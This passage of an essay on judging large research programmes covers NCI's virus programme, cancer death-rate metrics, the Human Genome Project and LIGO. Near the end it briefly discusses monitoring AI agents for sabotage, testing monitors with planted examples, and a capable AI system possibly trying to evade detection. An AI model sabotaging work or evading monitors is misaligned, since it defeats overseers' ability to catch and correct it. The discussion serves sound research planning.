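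Robert Huebner, one of the programme's leading figures, had joined NCI after becoming interested in human viruses that produced tumours in newborn hamsters. A colleague's memoir, *Steve Oroszlan*, describes how the team then looked for signs of these viruses in cancer patients, found none and stopped working on them. They had answered the question NCI was paying them to answer and needed a new one quickly, so they moved to retroviruses, which carry their genes as RNA and copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect.

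In 1969 Huebner and George Todaro suggested that animals inherit the genes of ancient retroviruses, including a gene that can turn a normal cell into a tumour cell, as *Kirsten Ras oncogene* explains. They called this gene an *oncogene*. It would usually stay silent, but chemicals, radiation or ageing could switch it on, so their theory did not require cancer to spread from one person to another.

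NCI ran the programme mostly through contracts. With a grant, a scientist proposes the project and outside experts judge it. With a contract, the agency decides what work it needs and picks a laboratory to do it. Contracts make sense when the agency knows what to order. In 1973 NCI's advisory board asked a committee under Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, to review the programme. The committee reported in 1974 that a small group of scientists controlled much of the money and had largely shut out everyone else. Some of the people who advised on contracts also received them. The committee wanted NCI to open the programme to other scientists and have outsiders review the contracts.

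Zinder's committee also argued that nobody had known enough in 1964 to justify such a narrowly targeted programme. That criticism is more useful to a funder than the one about contracts, because someone could have made it before NCI spent anything. Congress was more supportive. In March 1974 the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *National Cancer Act Amendments of 1974* (1974) recommended three more years of funding. It opened with the accomplishments of the national programme, which was then just over two years old.

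The programme did not find a virus behind most human cancer. A leading laboratory in New York reported several findings of retroviruses in human tumours, but other scientists could not substantiate them. Robert Gallo's team at NCI found the first real human retrovirus around 1980. In *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research*, Gallo recalls that a journal immediately rejected the discovery, with comments that everyone knew human retroviruses did not exist. The earlier false claims had contributed to this hostility.

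The most important result came from a test of where oncogenes come from. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt made a radioactive copy of *src*, a gene that a chicken retrovirus uses to cause tumours. They checked whether the copy would stick to the DNA of healthy birds, which it would do only if the two sequences matched. It stuck, which showed that the gene belonged to the birds and that the virus had picked up a copy long ago. Huebner and Todaro had been right that healthy cells contain genes that can cause cancer, but wrong to think those genes came from viruses. Researchers then found one oncogene after another, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, and Bishop and Varmus won the Nobel Prize in 1989.

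Retrovirus research also had a use nobody had planned. When AIDS appeared in 1981, scientists already knew about reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies a retrovirus's RNA into DNA. *Retroviral Antisense Transcripts and Genes* credits this knowledge with a key role in finding HIV and developing drugs against it.

Viruses cause roughly a tenth of human cancers worldwide, but retroviruses cause only a minority of these. In 1983 Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany found a human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, a discovery that eventually led to a vaccine of the kind NCI's planners had wanted.

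All this shows that the money was not wasted. It is weaker evidence for the way NCI spent it, because the *src* experiment was not a step on the flow chart and ordinary grants might well have paid for it. The same is true of gene cloning, which also came partly from research on tumour viruses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces one early method to the biochemist Paul Berg's 1970 application for a grant from the American Cancer Society, a charity.

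### Deaths or survival?

By the 1980s officials were telling Congress that the United States was close to the milestone of half of cancer patients surviving for five years. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), Bailar and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith argued that five-year survival was the wrong measure. Bailar had worked at NCI for many years and knew its statistics well.

Bailar and Smith judged progress by the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. Cancer deaths had risen by 56% between 1962 and 1982, but the population had grown and aged. After adjusting for both, they found that the rate had still risen by 8.7%, from 170.2 to 185.1 deaths per 100,000 people. They called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention. They also noticed that NCI had set its goal for 2000 in terms of deaths but still judged its past progress by survival.

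The death rate for all cancers had risen by 8% since 1950, but without lung cancer it had fallen by 13%. Some colleagues wanted to exclude lung cancer because its rising death rate dominated the overall figure. Bailar and Smith replied that anyone who did so should also exclude cancers of the stomach and cervix, which had become less deadly for reasons that had little to do with treatment. With all three excluded, the death rate had changed by less than 1%.

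The response was angry. Vincent DeVita, NCI's director, and David Korn of Stanford wrote to the journal that many people who died in 1982 had fallen ill between 1972 and 1975 or earlier, before the new money could have helped them. Peter Greenwald, who ran prevention at NCI, said that survival was the earlier indicator and that a fall in deaths would follow, according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986). He also insisted that the country could achieve the goal for 2000 if it made the effort. One of his advisers, Lewis Kuller, told the same meeting that Bailar was right.

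Greenwald and DeVita had a good point about the delay, which is a serious weakness of the death rate as an indicator. A funder who relies on it may not learn that a treatment works until a decade after doctors start using it. But even allowing for the delay, the target was out of reach. Bailar and Heather Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, repeated the analysis with 12 more years of data and found that the death rate in 1994 was 2.7% higher than in 1982 and only 1% below its 1991 peak.

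Another objection was that a single rate hides what is happening to different groups. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas pointed out that between 1950 and 1980 death rates had fallen in every age group under 50 and risen in the older ones. In that situation, the way statisticians adjust for age can decide the answer. They take the death rate in each age group and average the rates, using the age mix of a fixed reference population as weights. Suppose that deaths per 100,000 fall from 50 to 40 among the young and rise from 1,000 to 1,050 among the old. The first line uses a reference population that is 10% old, and the second uses one that is 20% old:

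```
before: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145    after: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,050 = 141
before: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 240    after: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,050 = 242
```

The same deaths can show a falling rate when adjusted to a younger population and a rising rate when adjusted to an older one. Bailar and Gornik used the 1990 population. They complained that federal officials and the American Cancer Society had announced recent progress using rates based on the 1940 and 1970 populations, which were younger and made the trend look better. The National Cancer Institute acknowledged that its own estimate of the recent fall was 2.6%, compared with Bailar and Gornik's 1%.

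Officials also had an easier target. Healthy People 2000, a separate federal programme, aimed for no more than 130 cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted to the 1940 population, which was only slightly below the rate at the time. The programme's third cancer review recorded that the country had met the target in 1995, five years early. A reader of that review could easily have missed that NCI's much larger goal was about to fail, so this was a milder case of the goal substitution seen in the Human Brain Project.

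### How early diagnosis can raise survival without saving anyone

Bailar and Smith distrusted survival rates because finding cancer sooner can raise them even if no one lives longer, an effect epidemiologists call *lead-time bias*. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he counts as a failure in the five-year survival rate, but if a scan finds it when he is 60, he counts as a success. He dies on the same day either way, and the earlier diagnosis makes him a cancer patient for seven more years.

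Screening can also find growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have caused harm. Suppose 100 people have dangerous cancers and 40 are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. A new test then finds 50 more people with harmless growths, all of whom survive. The survival rate rises to 60%, or 90 of 150 patients, although the same 60 people have died. A company could similarly raise the share of faults it fixes in an AI model by looking for trivial ones.

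There was good evidence that this was happening. In randomised trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more cancers in the screened group and found them earlier. They reported much better survival after diagnosis in that group, but about as many people died as in the unscreened group. In 1974 the wives of the president and vice-president announced that they had breast cancer, and many American women went for screening. Recorded breast cancer cases jumped that year, with no matching change in deaths. Recorded cases of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990 as a new blood test came into use, and Bailar and Gornik again saw no effect on deaths.

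In *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (2000), Gilbert Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin compared changes in five-year survival with changes in the death rate between 1950 and 1995 for the 20 most common types of solid tumour. Survival improved for all 20, but the death rate fell for only 12 and rose for the other eight. The correlation between the two changes was zero. Survival tended to improve most for the cancers that doctors were diagnosing more often, as one would expect if much of the improvement came from finding more cases. Welch and colleagues still considered five-year survival a valid measure in randomised trials, where doctors diagnose both groups in the same way.

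The economist Frank Lichtenberg replied in a re-examination with the same title. He argued that a cancer can become more common and more treatable at once, so deaths may rise even as each patient's chances improve. After controlling for the growth in new cases, he found a highly significant correlation between survival and deaths. This is a fair criticism of treating the zero correlation as proof that treatment had achieved nothing. But the number of recorded cases also depends on how hard doctors look for cancer, so Lichtenberg's adjustment cannot fully separate better treatment from more diagnosis. Survival probably contains some information about progress, but its error is of unknown size, which makes it a poor basis for a budget.

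Bailar's side has largely won the argument about measurement. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) calls death rates the best measure of progress, because changes in detection affect them less. The society still celebrates a "milestone" five-year survival rate of 70%, up from 49% in the mid-1970s.

### Who gets the credit for the fall since 1991?

The American Cancer Society reports that the U.S. cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, which it says averted about 4.8 million deaths. The American Association for Cancer Research more recently estimated the decline at 35%, according to The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026). The American Cancer Society credits less smoking, better treatment and earlier detection, but does not say how much each contributed.

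Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute used statistical models to estimate how many people would have died of five common cancers between 1975 and 2020 without any advances in prevention, screening or treatment. They then compared this estimate with the actual number of deaths. The table's figures come from the institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024).

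| Cancer | Deaths averted | Share from prevention and screening | Share from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% (less smoking) | 2% |
| Breast | 1 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | none |
| All five | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

Goddard's team counts more averted deaths from five cancers than the society counts from all cancers, but the two estimates cover different periods and use different comparisons. The society compares actual deaths with those expected if the death rate had stayed at its 1991 peak. Goddard's team compares them with those expected if people had gone on smoking as before, in which case lung cancer would have killed many more people than it did in 1991. Both totals therefore depend on assumptions about what would have happened, which nobody can check directly.

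The model also leaves out more than half of cancer deaths, including those from childhood cancers, leukaemias and lymphomas. This probably makes treatment look less important than it is. Bailar and Gornik, who were generally critical of cancer treatment, reported that death rates for the main childhood cancers had fallen by about half since the 1970s, entirely because of better treatment. But few children get cancer. In 1993 it killed 1,699 Americans under 15, out of about 530,000 cancer deaths at all ages.

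How much credit the campaigns deserve depends partly on their role in reducing smoking. Less smoking accounts for about 57% of the averted deaths in Goddard's model. Americans began to smoke less in the 1960s, before the National Cancer Act, and much of the later progress came from taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. NCI did some work on smoking, but in 1986 Kuller called the amount that federal health agencies spent on it ridiculous, given the size of the problem. If the campaigns get no credit for tobacco and all the credit for screening and treatment, they account for about 43% of the averted deaths.

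That probably gives the war on cancer too much credit. Doctors were using the smear test for cervical cancer well before 1971, and the first large trial of mammography began in the 1960s. Drug companies and foreign laboratories developed some of the treatments. NCI already existed and would have funded some of the rest without the war on cancer.

Breast cancer is the campaigns' strongest example of success. In the 1970s, Gianni Bonadonna in Milan and Bernard Fisher in the United States used NCI money to test giving women drugs after surgery to kill any remaining cancer cells. They reported promising results within about five years of the Act. DeVita's side had cited these trials against Bailar, and the breast cancer death rate did eventually fall. In Goddard's model, treatment averted about 750,000 breast cancer deaths, though hormone drugs also contributed.

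Comparing countries does not settle the question either. Jan Stjernswärd and colleagues at the World Health Organization wrote to the journal in 1986 that death rates in 28 developed countries had followed much the same pattern as in the United States. British rates also peaked around 1990 and then fell, though Britain had no American-style war on cancer. This suggests that most of the trend came from causes the countries shared. But one of those causes was American research, which British doctors could read and use as soon as it was published.

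Smoking would have been a better early indicator than survival, because cigarettes were known to cause deaths after a known delay, while nobody had established how a rise in survival would translate into fewer deaths. In 1990 a committee that NCI convened at the Senate's request recommended tracking "portents of change", such as reductions in tobacco use, alongside deaths. In 1997, when the death rate had barely started to fall, Bailar and Gornik correctly predicted that the decline would continue because people had been smoking less for decades.

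### The two Moonshots

President Barack Obama announced the Cancer Moonshot in January 2016 and put Vice-President Joe Biden, whose son had recently died of brain cancer, in charge. It aimed to make a decade's worth of progress in five years. Congress authorised $1.8 billion over seven years, and NCI spent the money on projects such as a network for research on immunotherapy and an atlas of how tumours develop. These may prove valuable, but nobody defined a year's worth of progress, so nobody can say whether the Moonshot met its aim.

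As president, Biden relaunched the programme in February 2022 with a better-defined goal, to cut the age-adjusted death rate by at least half within 25 years. Bailar would have approved of the measure. The date is another matter. Halving a rate in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7% a year:

```
0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50        0.985²⁵ ≈ 0.69
```

The second calculation uses the actual fall in the cancer death rate, which the American Cancer Society reports averaged 1.5% a year from 2014 to 2023. If that continues, the rate will fall by about 31% in 25 years and take about 46 years to halve. In the 1990s the society set a goal of halving the rate between 1990 and 2015, but its own analysis found a fall of 26%.

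There is also less smoking left to prevent, so the largest source of past progress will eventually shrink. But Goddard's team noted that papillomavirus vaccination and lung cancer screening came too late to affect their figures much. Biden's officials said in 2024 that the Moonshot was making real progress towards its 2047 goal. The latest death rates in the society's report are for 2023, and almost everyone who died of cancer that year had developed it before a programme launched in 2022 could have helped them.

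By late 2026 the Moonshot had a target but no dedicated research fund. The money from 2016 ran out in 2023, Congress did not renew it, and Biden left office in January 2025. NCI received $7.352 billion for fiscal 2026, an increase of less than 2%, according to a sponsored article in The Cancer Letter, *The end of “more money, more people, more trials”* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *The Directors* (2026) reported in January that NCI's payline, the cut-off rank for funding an application, had dropped to the top 4%, and that cancer centres were using their own money to keep laboratories open. In November the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm asked Congress to raise NCI's budget before temporary funding expires on 11 December, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACS CAN urges lawmakers to increase NCI funding in next appropriations bill* (2026).

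## Two projects that delivered: the Human Genome Project and LIGO

The Human Genome Project read the sequence of human DNA by 2003, and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detected a gravitational wave in 2015. Their histories include the same grand promises, hostile experts, delays and trouble among the leaders that recur in the histories of the Fifth Generation project, the Human Brain Project, fusion and the war on cancer. For years neither project had much of its promised result to show, but funders could tell from published numbers that each was getting closer.

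### Three billion letters

DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, but the sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred in a row. The project's scientists cut the DNA into large overlapping pieces, worked out where each belonged, read each piece in short fragments and used the overlaps to reconstruct the full sequence.

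*The Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, reports that biologists first seriously discussed sequencing the human genome in 1985, and that many thought the idea crazy or at best premature. The three ran the project for its main American and British funders. Critics held that biologists should test hypotheses rather than collect data, and predicted that such repetitive work would put off the best scientists. Many also feared for their own grants. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project at about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, led the part run by the NIH and bluntly dismissed the critics. When he left in 1992, some people feared the project would miss its deadline without him.

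Unlike Markram's simulation, the Human Genome Project relied on a known principle. Frederick Sanger had shown in the 1970s how to read DNA, but his method was far too slow and expensive for a whole human genome.

### Published goals and the cost per base

The Human Genome Project's managers published a five-year plan in 1990 and new ones in 1993 and 1998. Collins and his co-authors compared the plans' goals with the results. The maps in the table are sets of landmarks that show where a piece of DNA belongs.

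| Goal | Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 sites | 52,000 | October 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year | 1.4 billion | November 2002 |
| Cost per finished base | $0.25 | $0.09 | November 2002 |
| Known single-letter variants | 100,000 | 3.7 million | February 2003 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the part containing genes | 98% | April 2003 |

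The comparison flatters the project a little, because some of the targets, such as the one for variants, date from the 1998 plan, when the managers knew more about what they could do. But anyone could use the numbers to check whether the goal was within reach:

```
3 billion bases × $0.25 = $750 million
3 billion bases ÷ 500 million a year = 6 years
```

Centres could have lowered their cost per base by accepting more mistakes, so the project counted only "finished" bases, which had to be 99.99% accurate. Two other centres rechecked randomly chosen files from each centre. From 1996 the centres also released new stretches of sequence within 24 hours, so any biologist who had studied a gene could check its sequence for errors. The NIH phased out centres that fell behind on output and cost.

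The share of the genome completed was a much worse guide. In February 1999, more than eight years into a 15-year project, the centres had sequenced less than 15%. In the mid-1980s even the best-equipped laboratory could read only about 1,000 bases a day, and would have needed about 8,000 years to read the genome once. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres together read 1,000 bases a second, enough to cover the genome once in 35 days, though they had to read each stretch several times.

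The cost per base made the sequence affordable, but the centres might still fail to expand quickly enough. At the February 1999 meeting Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, proposed raising output tenfold within months. Centres that had tried to more than triple their output in a year had nearly always failed, and the new sequencing machines worked badly at first.

### Celera, completion and the wait for medicine

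In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the human genome and sell access to the data. Collins and colleagues write that Celera and the public project disagreed about free access to the data rather than technology, and that the heads of some large centres had wanted to speed up since the mid-1990s. But less than a year after Celera appeared, the public project brought its draft forward by 18 months, so the competition probably helped. Celera also gave the project something close to an outside comparison, because it was making the same product with its own money and method. The comparison was not fully independent, since Celera also used the public data. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

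The public project declared the sequence complete on 14 April 2003, more than two years early, in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, also reports that the project cost less than its $3 billion estimate. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the NIH's spending at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. But the yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $2.7 billion for the NIH before adjusting for inflation, and to $3.7 billion for the NIH and the department together. Adjusted for consumer prices, the combined total is roughly $3.1 billion in 1991 dollars. The project therefore cost about what its planners had estimated, and sequencing human DNA took only a small part of the money.

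When the Human Genome Project was declared complete, about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive DNA, had not been read, and would not be until 2022. The managers had aimed for the part that contains genes since the start of the final phase, so they did not relax the goal after missing it.

The medical benefits came much more slowly. In June 2000 President Bill Clinton predicted that the sequence would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Three years later Collins and colleagues expected genome science to begin revealing the hereditary causes of heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia "soon". A decade after the project ended, knowledge of human genetic variation had only begun to change medical practice. Researchers found that many common diseases are influenced by hundreds of variants, each with a small effect. Judged in 2003 by its promises to patients, the project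 would have been called a failure. It wasn't, because its leaders had also publicly set numerical targets for the sequence itself.

### How LIGO senses a gravitational wave

In 1916, Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. A passing wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that direction. Each LIGO detector is an *interferometer* with two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A partly reflecting mirror sends half of a laser beam down each arm, and mirrors at the far ends send the light back. The operators adjust the arms so that the returning beams cancel and almost no light reaches a sensor. When a wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the beams no longer cancel, and the sensor records the change.

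*Strain* is the change in length divided by the length. Physicists expected waves reaching Earth to have a strain of about 10⁻²¹:

```
10⁻²¹ × 4,000 metres = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres
```

This distance is a few hundred times smaller than a proton. Even in a quiet place the ground moves far more than that, so most of the work went into isolating the mirrors and reducing other noise. LIGO has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, 3,000 kilometres apart, so that a local disturbance such as a passing lorry shakes only one.

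### The sceptics and the change of director

Physicists had good reason to be wary of claimed detections of gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that large aluminium bars were picking up a few pulses a day, which was very hard to reconcile with accepted physics. Weiss (2017) recalls in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I* that if the pulses came from the centre of our galaxy, the galaxy would turn all its mass into gravitational waves within a few million years. About a dozen groups built similar detectors, and none could confirm the result.

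Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent years in the 1970s seeking funding for an interferometer. In 1983 advisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that later paid for LIGO, judged the science worth a substantial investment. They also warned that nobody knew how strong the signals would be and that the detectors would go far beyond anything physicists had built.

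Some astronomers thought the money would do more good elsewhere. In March 1991 the astrophysicist Tony Tyson of Bell Labs told a congressional committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to detect gravitational waves, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Tyson preferred small projects. Congress had refused to pay for construction in 1990 and nearly refused again in 1991, according to the American Institute of Physics' *LIGO* (1999).

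Tyson was right about the first detectors, but LIGO's leaders had not promised that these would find anything. Their 1989 proposal was to build initial detectors with a possibility of detecting gravitational waves, then advanced ones in the same buildings with a good chance of doing so.

The leaders were less skilled at running a large organisation. In 1987 an outside panel insisted that LIGO find a single director, and Rochus Vogt of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) took the job. Vogt organised the proposal but struggled to lead the growing project, and lost the post in 1994 after a meeting at the NSF, according to the Caltech Archives' *Thomas A. Tombrello Oral History Interview on LIGO*.

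Vogt's successor, Barry Barish, had just seen Congress cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and hired several of its staff. Barish (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II*, says the new plan for LIGO added about $100 million, bringing the cost to almost $300 million. The NSF had outsiders review the plan before approving it. In 1999 the NSF's director called LIGO "on-time and on-budget", but that referred to the 1994 budget, which was higher than the 1991 estimate of $211 million.

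Barish also set up an open collaboration to analyse the data. Even scientists at Caltech and MIT, who had built LIGO, had to join it to use the results. The Human Brain Project's leaders, by contrast, kept control of money that went to their own groups.

### Eight years of searching without a detection

LIGO began its first search in August 2002, when its detectors were still far from their design sensitivity. The number of gravitational-wave detections, the only direct measure of its success, was still zero when the sixth search ended in October 2010.

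LIGO's control rooms displayed a more useful number, the average distance at which a detector could pick up a merger of two neutron stars (the collapsed remains of large stars). General relativity predicts the waves from such a merger, and their strain is inversely proportional to the distance they have travelled. Physicists could therefore use the detector's measured noise to calculate how far away a merger could be and still produce a signal eight times stronger than the noise. They averaged the result over all directions because the detector is more sensitive to some parts of the sky than others.

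In 2010, five years before the first detection, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences*, published a way to turn that distance, *r*, into an expected number of detections:

```
galaxies in range = 4/3 × π × r³ × 0.0116
detections a year = galaxies in range × 0.0001
```

The distance is in megaparsecs, each about 3.26 million light-years, and 0.0116 is the number of galaxies like ours in a cubic megaparsec. The formula's last figure means one merger per galaxy every 10,000 years. The table applies this formula to LIGO's progress. The distances for 2005 to 2007 are for the Washington detector and come from *Sensitivity to Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescences* (2010). *Environmental Influences on the LIGO Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2014) gives the next distance.

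| Period | Average distance (megaparsecs) | Expected wait for one detection |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the 2005–2007 search | 12 | 125 years |
| Late in the same search | 16 | 50 years |
| 2009–2010 search | 20 | 26 years |
| Advanced LIGO, as designed | 197 | 10 days |

The searches lasted months or a couple of years, so the lack of detections was what the theory predicted. The NSF could also see why the next stage was worth funding. A detector with ten times the range covers a thousand times the volume of space, which contains about a thousand times as many galaxies.

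The merger rate was the least certain part of the estimate. Astronomers had based it on only three pairs of neutron stars in our galaxy, and the true rate could plausibly have been a hundred times lower or ten times higher. This uncertainty affects every row equally. Whatever the true rate, the expected number of detections would be about 1,800 times higher for Advanced LIGO than for the detector late in the 2005–2007 search. Even with the lowest plausible rate, Abadie and colleagues expected 0.4 detections a year, or one every two to three years.

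The distance at which a detector can pick up a signal doesn't account for the time it is switched off or out of adjustment. In the first search, LIGO's three instruments, two of them in Washington, collected usable data only 42%, 58% and 73% of the time, according to *First upper limits from LIGO on gravitational wave bursts*.

### September 2015

On 14 September 2015, within days of starting to collect data, the two Advanced LIGO detectors recorded the same signal 7 milliseconds apart. It came from two black holes, 36 and 29 times as heavy as the Sun, that had merged more than a billion light-years away. To find out how often noise could produce such a signal, the physicists shifted the timing of one detector's data so that a real wave could no longer line up in both, and any remaining matches had to be chance. After many such shifts, they estimated that noise would produce a match this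 strong less than once in 203,000 years (Abbott 2016, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*).

LIGO did not detect merging neutron stars until August 2017, and such mergers have proved much rarer than the likely estimate of 40 a year. The distance at which the detectors could pick them up was still a good guide, because reducing the noise also let LIGO detect black holes from further away. LIGO and its partners have since recorded more than 300 mergers, according to Portside, nearly all of them between black holes.

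### The warning signs they showed and lacked

| Supposed warning sign | Human Genome Project | LIGO |
|---|---|---|
| Grand promises | Yes, about medicine | Few: the first stage might find nothing |
| Hostile experts | Yes | Yes |
| Little to show for years | Under 15% of the sequence by February 1999 | No detections from 2002 to 2010 |
| Leadership trouble | Watson left in 1992 | Vogt lost the directorship in 1994 |
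| Rising cost | Little, after inflation | From $211m to almost $300m |
| An easier goal in place of the original | No | No |
| No known way to reach the goal | No | No |
| No outside check on results | No | No |

A funder can therefore conclude little from hostile experts, years without the main result or a change of leader on their own. Outsiders could recognise when each project had met its goal, and both projects used a physical method that already worked on a small scale.

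Their best indicators were also linked to the goal by accepted theory, meaning that people who disagreed about the project could still agree on how far a given value was from success. For the genome, making this link took only multiplication. LIGO needed general relativity, which had already correctly predicted how fast a pair of neutron stars would spiral together as they lost energy to gravitational waves. Tyson's objection was about sensitivity, so LIGO's critics and supporters were arguing about the same quantity. Fusion's triple product is also linked to its goal by accepted theory.

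A link is useful only if people report the measurement honestly. The genome centres' work was easier to check because anyone could sequence the same gene again. Outsiders could not build their own LIGO, so they had to rely more on its staff. But LIGO published its noise measurements, and its leaders tested their analysts. In 2010 a small group secretly added a false signal to the data, and the analysts found it and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake.

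### How far alignment research resembles them

Some safety work has a countable goal, as the Human Genome Project did. Suppose a team wants to prove mathematically that each of 2,000 programs controlling access to an AI system works as specified. It can report how many proofs it has finished and what each one costs, and outsiders can verify the proofs with a checker. But the proofs wouldn't show whether the AI system itself has acceptable aims. Nobody has a list of parts that could be checked one by one to show that a system is aligned.

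LIGO's years without a detection look more like the situation in AI safety. Suppose a company monitors its AI agents for sabotage and finds none in a year. Either the agents are behaving well or the monitor is missing the sabotage. The company can plant known examples of sabotage and count how many the monitor catches, much as LIGO's leaders planted a false signal. LIGO's scientists, however, could use general relativity to predict what a real signal would look like. No accepted theory predicts how closely a capable AI system's sabotage would resemble the planted examples, and the system, unlike a black hole, might try to avoid detection.

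Both projects could also define success before they began, which alignment researchers can do only for some tasks. Funders can still ask applicants to describe their work the way LIGO's leaders described their first stage. A grant proposal can state how likely the work is to succeed, what a null result would mean and what the next stage would need, even if the field has no theory as reliable as general relativity for estimating the odds.

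## Which warning signs separate failures from successes

A *warning sign* is a feature that is visible while a programme is running and is more common in failures than in successes. Delays, grand promises, hostile experts and leadership problems do not qualify, because the successes had them too. The table shows which of seven more specific candidates appeared in each of seven programmes. The years are when a public document showed the sign or somebody pointed it out, often some time after the problem began. A dash means the sign was absent.

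| Sign | Fifth Generation | Human Brain Project | Cancer campaigns | ITER | NIF | Human Genome Project | LIGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined goal | 1983 | 2014 | 1971 | – | – | – | – |
| Nobody assigned to the hardest part | 1983 | 2014 | 1986, partly | – | – | – | – |
| Single approach fixed early | 1982 | 2013 | 1964 | 2006 | 2009 | 1990 | 1989 |
| No outside comparison | 1992 | 2013 | – | – | – | Until 1998 | – |
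| Reviewers who benefit from continuation | 1992 | 2015 | 1974 | – | – | – | – |
| Goal substitution | 1992, partly | 2018 | 1986, partly | – | – | – | – |
| Indicators that count activity | – | 2024 | 2003 | 2025 | – | – | – |

The cancer column includes NCI's virus programme, which accounts for the 1964 and 1974 entries. The American fusion plan of 1976 is left out because Congress never funded it, so we can learn little about the plan from its failure.

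Several entries are debatable. NCI did some work on smoking, but far too little given the subject's importance. ICOT gets a dash in the last row because inferences per second measured what its machines could do, not how busy its staff were. ITER's entry in that row is its schedule index, which compares work done with work planned.

### Which signs appear early enough to help

Undefined goals, neglect of the hardest part, reviewers with a stake in the programme and goal substitution appear, at least partly, in all three disappointing programmes and in none of the other four. All seven programmes fixed on a single approach early, so doing so does not separate the disappointing ones from the rest. The genome centres and LIGO committed just as firmly as ICOT did, but to methods that already worked on a small scale.

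The lack of an outside comparison is harder to interpret. The Human Genome Project managed without one until 1998 because outsiders could check its sequence against a published standard of accuracy. ICOT had no such standard for knowledge processing, so only a comparison with rival methods could have shown whether its approach was any good. A funder probably needs either a published standard or a comparison with rival methods.

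The content of hostile experts' objections was more informative than their anger. McCarthy and the critics of the Human Brain Project each named something essential that was missing. Tyson, by contrast, objected to LIGO's sensitivity, which its leaders already planned to improve.

Other signs come too late to help. Programmes tend to switch to an easier goal after they can no longer reach the original one. Officials published their assessment of the Human Brain Project, which counted its users and publications, a year after the project closed. In 1983 even McCarthy did not foresee that ordinary workstations would catch up with ICOT's machines.

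Undefined goals and neglect of the hardest part are more useful warning signs, because outsiders noticed both within about a year of the start of ICOT and the Human Brain Project. Conflicts of interest came to light later, but mainly because nobody had looked for them. The European Commission could have asked in 2013 who sat on which board.

A problem with all these judgements is that anyone filling in the table already knows how the programmes ended. A reader who knew only LIGO's 1989 proposal might have marked its goal as undefined, because the proposal offered only a possibility that the first detectors would detect anything. A fairer test would give the founding documents to people who did not recognise the projects.

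### How little a common sign tells

Suppose a funder has records of ten projects, six of which failed. A warning sign appears in five of the six failures and two of the four successes.

```
all projects:      6 ÷ 10      = 60% failed
with the sign:     5 ÷ (5 + 2) = 71% failed
without the sign:  1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33% failed
```

Seeing this warning sign in a new project should raise a funder's estimate of the risk of failure only from 60% to 71%. Someone who studied only failures would overestimate the sign's importance, because nearly every failure has it.

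Ten projects are too few to show a rarer sign clearly, so this example uses 100 hypothetical projects with the same failure rate. The sign appears in 30 of the 60 failures and 4 of the 40 successes.

```
with the sign:     30 ÷ (30 + 4)  = 88% failed
without the sign:  30 ÷ (30 + 36) = 45% failed
```

The rare sign appears in only half the failures, but when it does appear, it is stronger evidence of failure than the common sign. It is five times as frequent among failures as among successes (50% against 10%), while the common sign is less than twice as frequent (83% against 50%). But the absence of the rare sign is less reassuring than the absence of the common one, and a project without the rare sign still has a 45% chance of failing.

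The signs in the table are probably closely related, so seeing two of them is weaker evidence of failure than it would be if they were independent. A programme with no defined goal, for example, is hard to compare with its rivals, and its leaders can easily swap the goal for another. If two signs were independent and each five times as common among failures as among successes, seeing both would raise the chance of failure to 97%. If they always appeared together, the chance would be 88%, the same as for one sign alone.

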